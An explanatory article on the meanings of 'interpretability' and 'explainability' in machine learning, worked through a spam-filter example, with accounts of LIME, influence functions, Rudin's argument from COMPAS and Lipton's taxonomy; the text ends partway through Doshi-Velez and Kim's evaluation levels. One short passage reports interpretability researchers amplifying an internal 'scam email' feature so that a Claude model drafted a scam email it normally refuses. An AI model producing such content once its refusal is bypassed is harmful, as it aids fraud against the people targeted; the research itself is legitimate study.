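# Interpretability and explainability in machine learning: what the words mean, and the case for naming the question instead

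## Models, explanation methods and the problem of naming them

In machine learning, "interpretability" and "explainability" usually refer to how well people can understand a model, which is a trained function that turns an input, such as an email, into an output, such as "spam". Researchers, companies and regulators apply the two words to models, to methods that produce information about models and sometimes to whole products. They disagree about what the words mean and whether they differ. Some want to keep the words distinct, and others want to define them precisely. Some judge explanations by the purpose they serve, and others would drop the labels and state which concrete question about a model a method can answer.

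A spam filter is a good running example because its purpose is familiar and its inputs are words that people can read. Renftle, Trittenbach and colleagues (2022) also use one in *Explaining Any ML Model?*, where they list seven questions that a recipient might have about it.

### Training, formulas and black boxes

Mathematically, the filter is a function from emails to two labels, "spam" and "not spam". Engineers fit this function to training data instead of writing it by hand. The data are pairs $(x_i, y_i)$, where $x_i$ represents an email and $y_i$ is its label. Engineers choose a type of function with adjustable parameters (a linear formula, a decision tree, a neural network), then run an algorithm that sets the parameters to minimize the error on the training data. If the collected emails are representative of emails in general, the error on new mail will be low as well. The procedure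 does not require the function to be one that a person can follow.

Sometimes one comes out anyway. A linear filter computes a score

$$y = a_0 + k_1x_1 + k_2x_2 + \dots + k_nx_n$$

where $x_1$ might count the word "prize" and $k_1$ is the weight that training gave to that word. With five words, anyone can read the filter off the page. Even so, Mumuni and Mumuni (2025), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, a survey of the field, warn that the weights become a poor guide when inputs are correlated: if "prize" and "winner" nearly always occur together, their separate weights no longer show what each contributes.

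A neural network also has a formula, which its owner can print. Gilpin, Bau and colleagues (2018) report in *Explaining Explanations* that one popular image classifier has about 50 million parameters and performs about ten billion arithmetic operations to classify a single picture. They count disclosing all these parameters and operations as a perfectly complete explanation, but no person can use it.

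A rule can be hard to understand because of the attributes it uses as well as its length. Renftle and colleagues distinguish interpreted attributes from technical attributes. Interpreted attributes are properties of an email that people can name, such as the sender's domain or the word count. Technical attributes exist only in the model's numerical representation. For example, a filter might use the rule "spam if the first principal component is above 2.3", where the principal component is a number that a statistical procedure computes by combining many others. The rule fits on one line, but the recipient learns nothing from it because nothing connects that number to what she knows about spam.

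People call a model a "black box" for two different reasons, which Rudin (2018) distinguishes in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*: the function is too complicated for any human to comprehend, or it is proprietary. Her main example of a proprietary model is COMPAS, a commercial tool that the US justice system uses to estimate whether someone will be arrested again after release. She reports that a model of three rules, using only age and the number of past crimes, is equally accurate. *How the machine thinks*, which includes spam filters among its cases, adds technical illiteracy as another source of opacity. A company could end the secrecy by publishing its filter, and a programming course would help with illiteracy, but neither would make a computation of ten billion operations comprehensible to a human.

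### Six explanations of one filter

Take an email headed "Claim your prize", with a link, from a sender the recipient does not know. Suppose that the filter is a large neural network, that it gives the email a spam probability of 0.90, and that it labels everything above 0.50 as spam. (The figures for this email are invented.)

One response is to replace the network with a short decision tree. The tree labels an email "not spam" if the sender is in the address book. It labels any other email "spam" if it contains both a link and the word "prize", and "not spam" otherwise. A recipient can trace her email through these three tests and predict the label of the next one without a computer. Such a tree is an inherently interpretable model, one that engineers build so that people can follow it directly. Rudin thinks that no all-purpose definition of such models is possible, but says they usually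 obey a constraint on their form, such as using few variables.

Researchers disagree about whether the replacement reduces accuracy. Mumuni and Mumuni hold that simple models tend to do worse on complex tasks. Rudin calls the general trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth, and reports that in a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, algorithms differed by at most 1% in performance. Her claim is strongest for data with naturally meaningful columns, so it may not hold for the raw text of emails.

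The other five kinds of explanation are post hoc, meaning they leave the trained network unchanged and produce information about it afterwards. A surrogate model is a simpler model that imitates the network. Engineers run the network on, say, 100,000 emails, record its labels, and train a small decision tree to predict those labels, including the wrong ones. If the tree gives the same label as the network for 95,000 of the emails, its fidelity is 95%. Simpler surrogates generally have lower fidelity, as Renftle and colleagues note, so someone has to decide how much fidelity to give up for a tree that fits on a page.

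This surrogate is a global explanation because it describes the network's behaviour across all mail. A local explanation concerns a single output. *Who is this Explanation for?* (2020) illustrates the distinction with the same example. A user may want to know why a particular email is spam, or may need to decide whether to trust the system at all. According to *Beyond Technocratic XAI* (2025), global methods mostly serve developers and validators, and local ones serve the people who operate a system or are subject to its decisions.

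Surrogates can be local as well. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced a method named LIME that fits a simple model to the neighbourhood of one input. For the prize email, LIME makes many copies with random words deleted, runs the network on every copy, gives more weight to the copies that are closest to the original, and fits a linear formula to the results. In symbols, LIME looks for the simple model $g$ that minimises

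$$\sum_j w_j \, \bigl(f(c_j) - g(c_j)\bigr)^2 + \text{penalty}(g)$$

where $c_j$ is one of the altered copies, $f(c_j)$ is the network's spam probability for that copy, $g(c_j)$ is the simple model's imitation of it, $w_j$ is the weight for closeness to the original, and the last term is a penalty for complexity. For text, the penalty simply forbids more than a fixed number of words.

The weights in that linear formula are a feature attribution, which gives a number for each part of the input, such as +0.25 for "prize", +0.10 for "claim" and −0.04 for "regards". Ribeiro and colleagues used such numbers to examine a classifier they had trained to separate newsgroup messages about Christianity from messages about atheism. The classifier reached 94% accuracy on messages kept out of training, but LIME attributed one of its predictions to the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re". "Posting", which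 has no connection with either subject, occurred in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class.

*A Survey of Explainable AI* (2023) interprets the weight of 0.15 for "Posting" to mean that removing the word lowers the probability of atheism from 0.58 to 0.43. That subtraction holds for the linear surrogate, but the classifier itself may return a different probability for the shortened message. Deleting words also cannot explain a filter that responds to the time a message was sent. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge the same limitation for images, where hiding patches of a photograph cannot explain a model that classifies sepia-toned pictures as "retro".

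A counterfactual explanation identifies a change to the input that would have changed the output. For example, if the sender had been in the address book, the filter would have returned "not spam". A counterfactual may not match the attribution. "Prize" has the largest weight in the email, but deleting it lowers the spam probability only to about 0.65, so the filter would still return "spam". Several counterfactuals can also be true of one email, so someone has to choose which to show.

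One can also answer with a training example: the filter learned from an earlier email, "Claim your reward", which carried the label "spam". Picking the most similar example is easy, but similarity does not establish that the example made any difference. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, ask instead how the prediction would change if the example had been missing from training. Retraining the model once for every example would take far too long, so they estimate the effect:

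$$\text{influence of } z = -\,u^{\top} H^{-1} v$$

Here $v$ lists, for each parameter, how fast the model's error on training example $z$ would change if that parameter moved a little. The list $u$ gives the same for the test email, and $H$ describes how the average training error curves around the trained parameters. The result approximates how the error on the test email would change if training example $z$ counted slightly more. For a simple classifier of handwritten digits, Koh and Liang removed each of the 500 most influential images in turn and retrained, and the actual changes in error closely matched the estimates. They also found images of a 7 that made the model less likely to recognise another 7, which a search for similar examples would have presented as support. *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020) applies the idea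 to text with the sign reversed, so a positive score means the model would be less confident without the training example.

The last kind describes a component inside the model. Anthropic, which develops the Claude language models, reported in 2024 that it had extracted millions of "features", recurring patterns of activity across many artificial neurons, from Claude 3 Sonnet. One feature becomes active when the model processes a scam email. Claude normally refuses to write such emails, but it drafted one when the researchers artificially raised this feature's activity. This is better evidence than a correlation because it shows that the feature can affect the output. However, a recipient who learns that her email activated a scam feature still does not know which words activated it, or whether the label would have been different without the feature. In later work on Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic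 identified activity patterns for 171 emotion words.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

Fidelity compares outputs only. Faithfulness also requires the explanation to accurately reflect how the model produces its outputs. Plausibility is how convincing people find the explanation, whether or not it is faithful.

Suppose a spam filter uses only a list of sender domains, and nearly every email from those domains contains the word "prize". A surrogate model built on words might match the filter's labels 97% of the time, with the rule "spam because it contains 'prize'". Recipients would find this explanation believable. But if a charity whose domain is on the list deleted the word from its raffle newsletter, the filter would still block the newsletter.

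Rudin describes the same error where more is at stake. Most models that predict re-arrest use age and criminal history but not race, and all three are correlated in the data she has worked with. A surrogate could therefore reproduce a model's predictions fairly well with the rule that a person "is predicted to be arrested because they are black", even though the model never uses race. She thinks the news organisation ProPublica made this mistake when it fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Part of her remedy is to call such results "summaries of predictions" or "trends" instead of explanations.

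She also argues that post hoc explanations must be wrong somewhere, since one with perfect fidelity would make the original model unnecessary. This is convincing for surrogates that stand in for the whole model, but less so for partial statements. For example, "The filter ignores attachments" can be exactly true without replacing the filter.

The newsgroup classifier is the reverse case. "Posting" and "Host" are absurd reasons for classing a message as atheist, but the explanation that cited them was valuable because it exposed what the classifier had picked up. A developer who kept only the explanations that users found sensible would have discarded it. Gilpin and colleagues pass on a related warning that people who rate explanations favour simple ones, so researchers who rely on those ratings may build persuasive systems instead of transparent ones.

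### How the name "explainable AI" spread

People wanted explanations from AI systems before the methods above existed. *An Explainable Artificial Intelligence System for Small-unit Tactical Behavior* (van Lent, Fisher and Mancuso, 2004) already used the abbreviation XAI, for a feature of a US Army training game. After a mission, the player could click on a computer-controlled soldier and choose from a menu of questions about what its platoon was doing. Van Lent et al. were motivated by programs such as Mycin, a 1970s medical system that diagnosed illness with a complex set of rules, and recalled that doctors had been unwilling to take such systems' diagnoses on faith. An explanation can retrace hand-written rules and tasks, but a trained network has no such list of steps.

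DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, made the name "explainable AI" prominent with its programme of that name, which ran from 2017 to 2021. Gunning's slides for prospective contractors, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), began with six questions from a user, including "Why did you do that?", "When do you fail?" and "How do I correct an error?" In *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Program*, Gunning and Aha later described the goal as systems that end users could understand and appropriately trust. DARPA planned three technical routes: neural networks that learn explainable features, more structured models labelled "Interpretable Models", and methods that infer an explainable model from any black box. DARPA therefore used "interpretable" for one way of being "explainable", whereas Rudin contrasts the two terms and Mumuni and Mumuni use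 them interchangeably.

Gunning's six questions were specific, and a method could succeed at one and fail at another. The name that spread doesn't specify which question a method answers. A company can sell a spam filter as "explainable" because it displays word weights, because a decision tree imitates it with 95% fidelity, or because its engineers can trace a prediction to old training mail. A charity that wants its newsletter delivered needs a counterfactual, and the word weights may lead it to delete the wrong word. An engineer who suspects that training emails were mislabelled gets little help from the tree. Renftle and colleagues complain that researchers have no agreed criteria for what a method must achieve to make a model interpretable, so neither the charity nor the engineer can tell from the label whether the product will help.

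## Whether the two words mean one thing or two

### One kind of understanding, several ways to reach it

Miller (2018) treats "interpretability" and "explainability" as synonyms in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of more than 250 social-science publications on how people explain things to each other. He defines both words as the degree to which an observer can understand the cause of a decision. He uses one definition because people can reach this understanding in more than one way. An engineer can build a spam filter whose decisions are easy to follow, or leave the filter as it is and explain its decisions afterwards. If either approach works, the recipient understands why her email went to spam, so a single concept covers the result.

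Miller separates "interpretability" and "explainability" from "explanation", the act of explaining a decision to someone, and from "justification", which gives reasons why a decision is good whether or not those reasons produced it. For example, "Most emails like this one are fraud" could justify labelling an email as fraud, even if the filter chose that label because of the sender's domain.

Christoph Molnar's textbook on interpretable machine learning follows Miller. In an older edition of the chapter *Interpretability*, Molnar says he will use the two words interchangeably and keep "explanation" for individual predictions. He also gives a second definition, the degree to which a human can consistently predict the model's result. A person can predict a result without understanding its cause. For example, a charity whose newsletter lands in spam every month can correctly predict next month's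 result without knowing why it happens.

The current edition is less clear-cut. It is still titled *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2025), with a subtitle about making black box models "explainable", and its *Introduction* treats interpretable machine learning and explainable AI as two names for one field. But *Inherently Interpretable Machine Learning* (Zschech, Weinzierl and Kraus, 2026) quotes the 2025 edition as calling explainability "a stronger term requiring interpretability and additional context". That definition distinguishes the two words, so it is worth checking the edition before citing Molnar as equating them.

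Some people use the words interchangeably so they can get on with their subject. In the lecture slides *Achieving interpretable machine learning by functional decomposition of black-box models*, Schmid (2026) notes that usage is ambiguous and chooses not to distinguish the words that day.

Treating the two words as synonyms is reasonable when all that matters is whether someone understands a decision. It is less helpful to someone choosing between a model that people can read directly and a model that needs a separate explanation, because the two fail differently. A person can misread a short decision tree, but the tree is the model itself. A person can understand an explanation of a neural network perfectly and still be wrong about the network. This is the best reason for having two words, though people who want two words distinguish them in very different ways.

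### Definitions that separate them

Saeed and Omlin (2021), in *Explainable AI (XAI)*, reviewed 58 papers, most of them surveys, and found so little agreement that they proposed their own pair of definitions. Löfström, Hammar and Johansson (2022), in *A Meta Survey of Quality Evaluation Criteria in Explanation Methods*, met the same problem when they tried to compare explanation methods. Zschech and colleagues collected definitions from thirteen works in an appendix, including a pair by Berente and colleagues (2021). Three of the thirteen have no definition of explainability.

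Other definitions come from particular fields. *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler, 2026) is for physicists, and the blog post *Interpretability vs. Explainability in Cheminformatics* is for people who apply machine learning to chemistry. *Explain to Decide* (Rogha, 2023) is about people who make decisions with AI assistance.

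| Source | Interpretability | Explainability |
|---|---|---|
| Rudin | A model with a restricted form that people can follow | A second model, built afterwards to imitate a black box |
| Löfström and colleagues | A passive property of the model, close to transparency | An active process in which a method explains the model to a user |
| Gambhir and colleagues | The ability to understand or approximate a model's inner workings | The ability to connect that understanding to existing knowledge in the field |
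| Saeed and Omlin | How much sense the insights make, given what the audience knows | Providing insights to a particular audience to meet a need |
| Berente and colleagues, quoted by Zschech and colleagues | Whether a particular person can understand the algorithm | Whether at least someone can codify and understand it |
| Rogha | "Why?": how the output relates to the input | "How?": the internal procedure behind the output |
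| *Interpretability vs. Explainability in Cheminformatics* | "How?": rules that one can follow to the decision | "Why?": the rationale for a decision, often given afterwards |

Löfström and colleagues treat interpretability as a property of the model. A short decision tree is interpretable even if nobody reads it, and explaining starts when a method presents something to a user. Berente and colleagues instead treat explainability as a property of the algorithm and say that interpretability depends on the reader, so the same tree could be interpretable for its engineer but not for her customer. Miller also contrasts a property with an act, but he calls the property "explainability" and the act "explanation". Much of the disagreement among these accounts is about which noun to use.

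Gambhir and colleagues draw a more substantial distinction, between a model's structure and its scientific content. Newton's law of gravity is interpretable because it is a short formula with one constant, and it would be just as easy to follow if the constant had the wrong value. It is also explainable because physicists can connect the formula and its constant to what they know about gravity. A model can be interpretable without being explainable. Cosmologists describe the density of a dark matter halo, the cloud of dark matter surrounding a galaxy, with simple formulas that they fit to simulations. They know how each parameter changes the density curve, but they cannot explain why the curve has that shape.

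A spam filter can also be interpretable and not explainable in the physicists' sense, as with the rule "spam if the first principal component is above 2.3". This is a defect worth being able to describe, but Renftle and colleagues describe it more directly by saying that the rule uses a technical attribute.

Gambhir and colleagues believe that their definitions match common usage in AI, but leave open whether the definitions are good. The match is doubtful, because Saeed and Omlin associate domain knowledge with interpretability, not with explainability as Gambhir and colleagues do. Saeed and Omlin also use "domain knowledge" to mean the knowledge of a particular audience, such as doctors or the people affected by a decision, whereas Gambhir and colleagues mean what scientists have learned about the system under study.

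Defining interpretability by what makes sense to an audience also brings it close to plausibility. Under Saeed and Omlin's definition, the discovery that the newsgroup classifier relied on the word "Posting" would score low on interpretability, however useful it was to the developers. Saeed and Omlin do ask whether an explanation is reasonable for the model's decision, but they do not include this condition in their definition.

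Researchers also disagree about whether a model can be explainable without being interpretable. Gambhir and colleagues say that, in general, such models do not exist, because one has to understand some part of a model before relating it to anything else. For Rudin, a model that needs a separate explanation is the standard case of one that is not interpretable. The disagreement is partly verbal. Gambhir and colleagues count it as partial interpretation when a physicist feeds a network different inputs and observes its responses, and Rudin would not call a network interpretable on that basis. Even so, "explainable but not interpretable" is the normal description of a neural network in Rudin's usage and a contradiction in Gambhir and colleagues' usage.

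Sources also disagree about which question each word answers. Rogha assigns "why" to interpretability and "how" to explainability, even though he has just reported that Gilpin and colleagues define an explanation as an answer to a "why" question. Schmid quotes a definition similar to Rogha's, in which explainability concerns a system's internal logic and mechanics. The cheminformatics post reverses the two. Packt's *Understanding the difference between interpretability and explainability*, a textbook chapter, insists that people should not use the words interchangeably, but acknowledges that most practitioners make no distinction and that many academics reverse the book's definitions.

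The reversal is easy to make because "why" and "how" overlap in ordinary English. "It contained the word 'prize'" can answer both "Why did the filter block my email?" and "How did the filter come to block my email?", and an engineer could answer either by describing the network's layers. Miller points out that a why-question usually implies a comparison with some alternative, and this is a better guide to what the person wants to know than the choice of word.

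### Four filters, different verdicts

The disagreements become easier to see with four versions of the spam filter.

- A five-node tree, with two tests and three outcomes. It labels an email "not spam" if the sender is in the address book. Otherwise it labels the email "spam" if it contains "prize", and "not spam" if it does not.
- A tree of the same kind with a thousand leaves, and therefore 999 tests.
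- A neural network with a feature attribution for each email, such as +0.25 for "prize".
- A neural network in which researchers have matched internal components to named concepts, as Anthropic did with the feature for scam emails.

None of the four works in the next table judges all of these cases, so most of the verdicts are applications of their definitions.

| Filter | Rudin | Löfström and colleagues | Gambhir and colleagues | Saeed and Omlin |
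|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five-node tree | Interpretable | Interpretable, with nothing explained yet | Interpretable and explainable | Neither word applies until someone gives an audience an insight |
| Thousand-leaf tree | Disputable | Disputable | Somewhat interpretable; explainable where its tests fit what people know about spam | Depends on which part someone shows to whom |
| Network with feature attribution | Black box with an explanation | Not interpretable, but explained | Barely interpretable, with some help from the attribution | Explainable, and interpretable if the words make sense to the recipient |
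| Network with named components | Fits neither category well | Explained; unclear whether the model is now interpretable | Partly interpretable and partly explainable | Explainable, and interpretable for people who know the concepts |

The five-node tree is the easiest case. Gambhir and colleagues suggest that shallow decision trees can be both interpretable and explainable, and Rudin's examples include short logical models. The result is odd only under Saeed and Omlin's definition. They define interpretability as the degree to which insights make sense, and describe insights as the output of an explainability technique. Nobody has applied a technique to the bare tree, so there are no insights yet to make sense of. One could reply that the tree is its own explanation, but then the two words mean nearly the same thing for this filter.

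The thousand-leaf tree is a harder case. If the tree is balanced, an email passes through about ten of the 999 tests, because ten yes-or-no tests can separate 1,024 outcomes. The recipient can trace those ten tests and learn exactly why the email went to spam. By Miller's definition, which concerns the cause of a decision, she understands the decision. But nobody can read all 999 tests and form an idea of how the filter treats mail in general.

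Rudin's paper supports both verdicts. She cites the psychological finding that people can handle about seven things at once, give or take two, and criticises algorithms that use 200 conditions where five would be just as accurate. But she also says that a logical model can be large and still interpretable if the explanation for each case is small. The verdict depends on whether someone wants to understand one decision or the whole filter, and "interpretable" can refer to either. It also depends on the reader. Sokol (2023) places models on a spectrum of opaqueness and says that observers will differ on whether a given model is comprehensible, so there may be no number of leaves at which a tree stops being interpretable for everyone.

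The verdicts on the network with word weights contradict each other. Rudin, like Löfström and colleagues, would call the network explained but not interpretable. Under Saeed and Omlin's definition, the same weights can be highly interpretable because any recipient knows what "prize" means. Researchers also classify the method itself differently. Gambhir and colleagues mention Shapley values, a common form of feature attribution, as "interpretability metrics", while the cheminformatics post lists SHAP, a method for computing them, under explainability. If a company advertised its filter as interpretable, a customer therefore could not tell whether it was a readable model or a network with a list of familiar words beside each result.

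The network with named components fits the physicists' definitions best. By those definitions, finding a recurring pattern of activity and showing what it does to the output is interpretability, and recognising the pattern as "scam email" is explainability. Researchers can succeed at one and fail at the other, as they often do with image classifiers. Gambhir and colleagues say that researchers can inspect what a layer of an image classifier responds to without being able to relate it to anything physically meaningful.

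Rudin's two categories do not cover this case well. The network has none of the restrictions that make a model interpretable in her sense, and the named feature is not an explanation, because she describes explanations as separate models that replicate most of a black box's behaviour. If interpretability is a passive property of the model, as Löfström and colleagues hold, naming a component cannot change it, because the network's parameters stay the same. Yet engineers now understand part of the network that they did not understand before. Calling the network more interpretable means accepting that interpretability depends partly on what people know.

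### Rudin's argument for separation

Rudin keeps the two words separate because she thinks that giving similar names to two different things hides a risk.

Rudin starts by arguing that a readable surrogate that matched a black box on every input would make the black box unnecessary, so a surrogate for a black box that is needed must differ from it on some inputs. She then considers an explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time. Because it is wrong the other 10% of the time, she argues, one cannot trust the explanations and so cannot trust the black box.

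The 10% of emails on which the surrogate and the filter disagree are less worrying, because an engineer who has both models can run them on the same email and discard the explanation whenever the labels differ. Out of 100,000 emails, she would discard 10,000 explanations. In the other 90,000 cases the labels agree, but the surrogate may have reached the same label for a different reason, like the surrogate that cited "prize" when the filter used only sender domains. So at most 90% of the explanations are right, and the true figure may be much lower.

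The final step of Rudin's argument is weaker. A bad explanation does not make the filter inaccurate, and the engineer can measure its accuracy on new mail without any explanation. But she cannot check whether the filter's labels are based on good reasons. This limit matters more for a prediction about a defendant than for a label on an advertisement, and Rudin directs her argument at high-stakes decisions.

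Most of her evidence is about COMPAS, the commercial tool for predicting re-arrest. She compares it with a rule list that an algorithm named CORELS learned from data on Broward County, Florida. The list predicts an arrest within two years for

- men aged 18 to 20,
- people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences,
- people with more than three prior offences,

and no arrest for everyone else. This version uses sex as well as age and past crimes, though Rudin describes that input as optional. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors, yet the two have similar rates of correct and incorrect predictions on the Broward County data.

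The list looks like a rule of thumb, but CORELS did not produce it by simplifying a better model. It searches for the rule list that minimises

$$\frac{\text{misclassified training cases}}{\text{all training cases}} + \lambda \times \text{number of rules}$$

where $\lambda$ is the price of an extra rule. With $\lambda = 0.01$, a longer list wins only if each extra rule reduces the training error by at least one percentage point. Checking every possible list one by one would take far too long, so CORELS uses mathematical shortcuts to rule out most of them. It found the best list for these data in under a minute.

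The short list also has practical advantages. People type the COMPAS factors in from a survey. If they get 1% of the entries wrong and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one error in 130 entries is $1 - 0.99^{130}$, or about 73%. (Rudin says only that it is more than half.) For three entries it is about 3%, and a defendant could check all three. Rudin also reports that COMPAS does not include the seriousness of the current charge and that judges are meant to account for it separately, which many may not know. A judge reading the rule list would notice that the charge is missing.

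This is good evidence for using the rule list instead of COMPAS. It is weaker evidence about explaining complicated models, because COMPAS is not one. Rudin notes that experts designed it without a standard machine-learning algorithm, and that its documentation suggests people could interpret it if the company published it. COMPAS is a black box because it is a trade secret. The secrecy also limits her criticism of ProPublica's linear model, because she cannot inspect the COMPAS formula to prove that it does not use race.

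Image classifiers provide a more direct test of post hoc explanation. A saliency map is a feature attribution that highlights the parts of a picture that mattered to the output. Rudin shows two saliency maps for a photograph of a dog, one for the evidence that it shows a Siberian husky and the other for the evidence that it shows a transverse flute, and they look essentially the same. *On the Relationship Between Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (Leblanc, 2023) reproduces maps from two classifiers of handwritten digits, one trained on the correct labels and the other on random labels. Those maps were also similar, although the second classifier could not have learned what any digit looks like. Someone who saw only the maps could easily conclude that both classifiers had learned to recognise a zero.

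### Whether one has to choose

Leblanc wrote his paper partly as a reply to Rudin. He accepts much of her argument, including the claim that explanations are necessarily wrong, but he rejects the idea that interpretable models make explanations unnecessary. He calls a model interpretable to the extent that a given person can understand its decision process by considering the model alone. He thinks there is much about a model that a person cannot learn this way.

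He illustrates this with Anscombe's quartet, four small datasets that have nearly identical averages, correlations and best-fitting straight lines but look very different on a graph. Someone who has only the formula for the line can follow it completely without knowing which dataset it came from or whether a line was a sensible choice. The five-node tree has the same limitation. It shows that "prize" leads to "spam", but not which old emails led the training algorithm to choose that word, or how many raffle newsletters the rule blocks by mistake.

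Fairness is a more serious example. Leblanc points out that leaving a sensitive attribute out of a model does not make the model fair, because other attributes can carry the same information. Rudin's rule list, for instance, does not mention race, but it uses age and criminal history, which are correlated with race in her data. To find out whether the list wrongly flags black defendants more often than white ones, someone has to run it on many cases and count the errors for each group, because reading the three rules is not enough. If they find a difference, they can then read the rules to see which one is responsible.

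Leblanc also argues that explanations are safer when the model is readable. TreeSHAP, a fast algorithm for computing feature attributions for trees, can give a non-zero attribution to a feature that has no influence on the prediction. An engineer can discover this mistake by looking for the feature in a small tree, but probably not in a huge ensemble of trees. Leblanc cites a study in which methods of ranking features disagreed less as the number of features fell, though they still disagreed noticeably on small tasks with a simple linear model. Löfström and colleagues agree that explanation methods are useful for decision trees as well as for opaque models.

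The paper makes its case without an experiment, and Leblanc ends by asking others to test the benefits he expects. He also exaggerates when he says that people must trust explanations of black boxes blindly, since some explanations are easy to check. If a company says that its filter would have accepted an email from a sender in the address book, the recipient can check this without seeing inside the network, by adding the sender and having the email sent again. The difficulty that Rudin and Leblanc describe is much greater for claims about how a model reaches its output than for claims about what the output would be.

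None of this is a reason to prefer COMPAS to the rule list. Leblanc would keep the readable model and also explain it, and Rudin's argument does not rule that out.

A different objection is the trade-off that Gambhir and colleagues describe between interpretability and expressivity, which is the range of functions that a type of model can represent. This is compatible with Rudin's claim that the trade-off between interpretability and accuracy is a myth. A tree with two tests can represent far fewer functions than a neural network, but this reduces accuracy only when the tree cannot represent the pattern in the data. Researchers are still examining the assumption that readable models predict less well, for example in *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-Off* (Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues, 2026).

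Zschech and colleagues restate Rudin's division in 2026, in a paper whose subtitle presents inherently interpretable machine learning as "a contrasting paradigm to post-hoc explainable AI". The contrast is between "inherently" and "post-hoc", and it would remain if both nouns were the same. Other works pair such qualifiers with the nouns differently. One quoted in the paper's appendix calls the building of readable models "ante-hoc explainability", Lipton writes of "post hoc interpretability", and Gambhir and colleagues apply "intrinsic" and "post-hoc" to both words. Everyone in this dispute can distinguish a model that people can read from one that someone explains afterwards, so Rudin can keep her distinction without winning the argument about the nouns.

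### What to build, and what one learns from it

The distinction is most useful to someone who has not yet chosen a model. Rudin suggests two rules that a government could adopt for high-stakes decisions. One would forbid a black box wherever an interpretable model performs equally well. The weaker rule would require anyone who introduces a black box to report how accurate the interpretable alternatives are. A court choosing between COMPAS and the rule list could apply either rule and get a clear answer.

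In a less clear case, a vendor could submit the thousand-leaf tree as its interpretable model, and the government would have to explain why it does or doesn't qualify. Without an all-purpose definition, each rule would have to specify its own limit. A usable limit for re-arrest predictions, which avoids both disputed words, would be "no more than ten conditions, each using something that a judge can name."

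Choosing the readable model also leaves most of the later questions open. A defendant can read the three rules, find the one that applies to him and see that he would have received a different prediction with one fewer prior offence. But he cannot learn from the rules how often they are wrong about people with his record, or whether data from Broward County are relevant where he lives.

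## Attempts at a precise definition

A vendor can call the thousand-leaf tree interpretable and a regulator can deny it, even though both know exactly how the tree works. Many researchers conclude that the word needs a better definition. A precise definition should lead the vendor and the regulator to the same verdict. The tree is a good case to check a proposed definition against, because a person can easily follow the ten or so tests applied to one email but not all 999 together.

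### Lipton's separate meanings

*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) observes that papers often called a model interpretable without defining the term. After reading the literature, Lipton concluded that the word was ill-defined and that these claims therefore had a "quasi-scientific character". He did not find an unwritten definition that everyone shared.

Lipton thinks people ask for interpretability when the error that a training algorithm minimises leaves out something they care about. One of his examples is a model that predicted a lower risk of dying from pneumonia for patients who also had asthma. This matched the data, because hospitals had treated those patients more aggressively. But a hospital that used the model to decide who needed urgent care would have withdrawn the treatment that kept these patients alive. Testing the model on more patients from the same hospitals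 would not have revealed the problem. Lipton lists five things that people hope to get from interpretability: trust, clues about causes, good performance under new conditions, useful information and fair decisions.

He then divides the ways of meeting these hopes into transparency, which concerns how a model works, and post hoc interpretability, which concerns what else people can learn from it. Transparency has three forms.

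- **Simulatability:** a person can take the input and the parameters and work through every calculation in a reasonable time.
- **Decomposability:** every input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation.
- **Algorithmic transparency:** people understand the training algorithm, for example because they can prove that it will reach a unique solution.

Simulatability can refer to the size of the whole model or to the work needed for one prediction. Lipton points out that a decision tree can be very large and still need little work for one prediction. His terms apply to four spam filters as follows.

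| Filter | Simulate the whole model | Simulate one email | Decomposable | Algorithmically transparent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear formula with 50,000 word weights | No | Yes, by adding the weights of the words that occur | Yes | Yes |
| Linear formula with three principal components | Yes | Yes, once a computer has supplied the three numbers | No | Yes |
| Thousand-leaf tree | No | Yes, in about ten steps | Yes, if each test concerns a word or a sender | Depends on the training algorithm |
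| Large neural network that reads words | No | No | Only the inputs | No |

With this table, the vendor and the regulator can agree on every fact about the tree. They can also see why "linear models are interpretable and neural networks are not" is too simple. Lipton says a linear model with enough inputs can be less transparent than a compact neural network. He also observes that a linear model often needs heavily processed inputs to perform as well as a network, and it then loses its decomposability.

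Even a decomposable model can mislead. Lipton mentions that the association between vaccination and flu risk can be positive or negative depending on which other inputs a model has. In an invented example, 800 of 1,000 old people are vaccinated, and 10% of the vaccinated and 20% of the others catch flu. Among 1,000 young people, 200 are vaccinated, and the rates are 1% and 2%. Vaccination halves the risk in both groups. But when the groups are combined, 8.2% of vaccinated people and 5.6% of the rest catch flu, so a model without age as an input would give vaccination a positive weight. A reader could understand how the model uses that weight and still wrongly conclude that vaccination raises the risk of flu.

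Lipton distinguishes four kinds of post hoc interpretability: explanations in words, visualisations, local explanations and explanations by example. He is wary of explanations in words. In one system, researchers trained a second model to describe a game-playing program's strategy by imitating human players' explanations, so its descriptions could sound plausible without describing what the program did. Lipton adds that people have none of the three forms of transparency, so if human decisions are interpretable at all, it is because people can talk about them afterwards.

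Lipton proposes qualifying every claim. Anyone who calls a model transparent should say in which sense and show that it is. Anyone who offers a post hoc method should state its objective and give evidence that the method achieves it. This works well for the thousand-leaf tree, but only by replacing the disputed word with narrower ones, which are still somewhat imprecise. Lipton admits that "reasonable time" is subjective, though he expects the disagreement to cover only several orders of magnitude. That range is still wide, since ten tests and 999 tests differ by only about two orders of magnitude.

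### Definitions that depend on an audience

In *Towards a Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017), Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim define interpretability as the ability to explain something, or present it in understandable terms, to a human. This is close to a dictionary entry, and whether the tree is "understandable" is as open to dispute as whether it is "interpretable". Their three levels for evaluating explanations are more useful, and researchers still use them, including Zhong (2026) in *GFGE*. All three levels could apply to a spam filter.

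- **Application-grounded:** real users perform the real task. For example, researchers give charities the filter's explanations and count how many get their newsletters delivered.
- **Human-grounded:** people perform a simplified task. Volunteers might see an explanation and a new email, and then predict the label.
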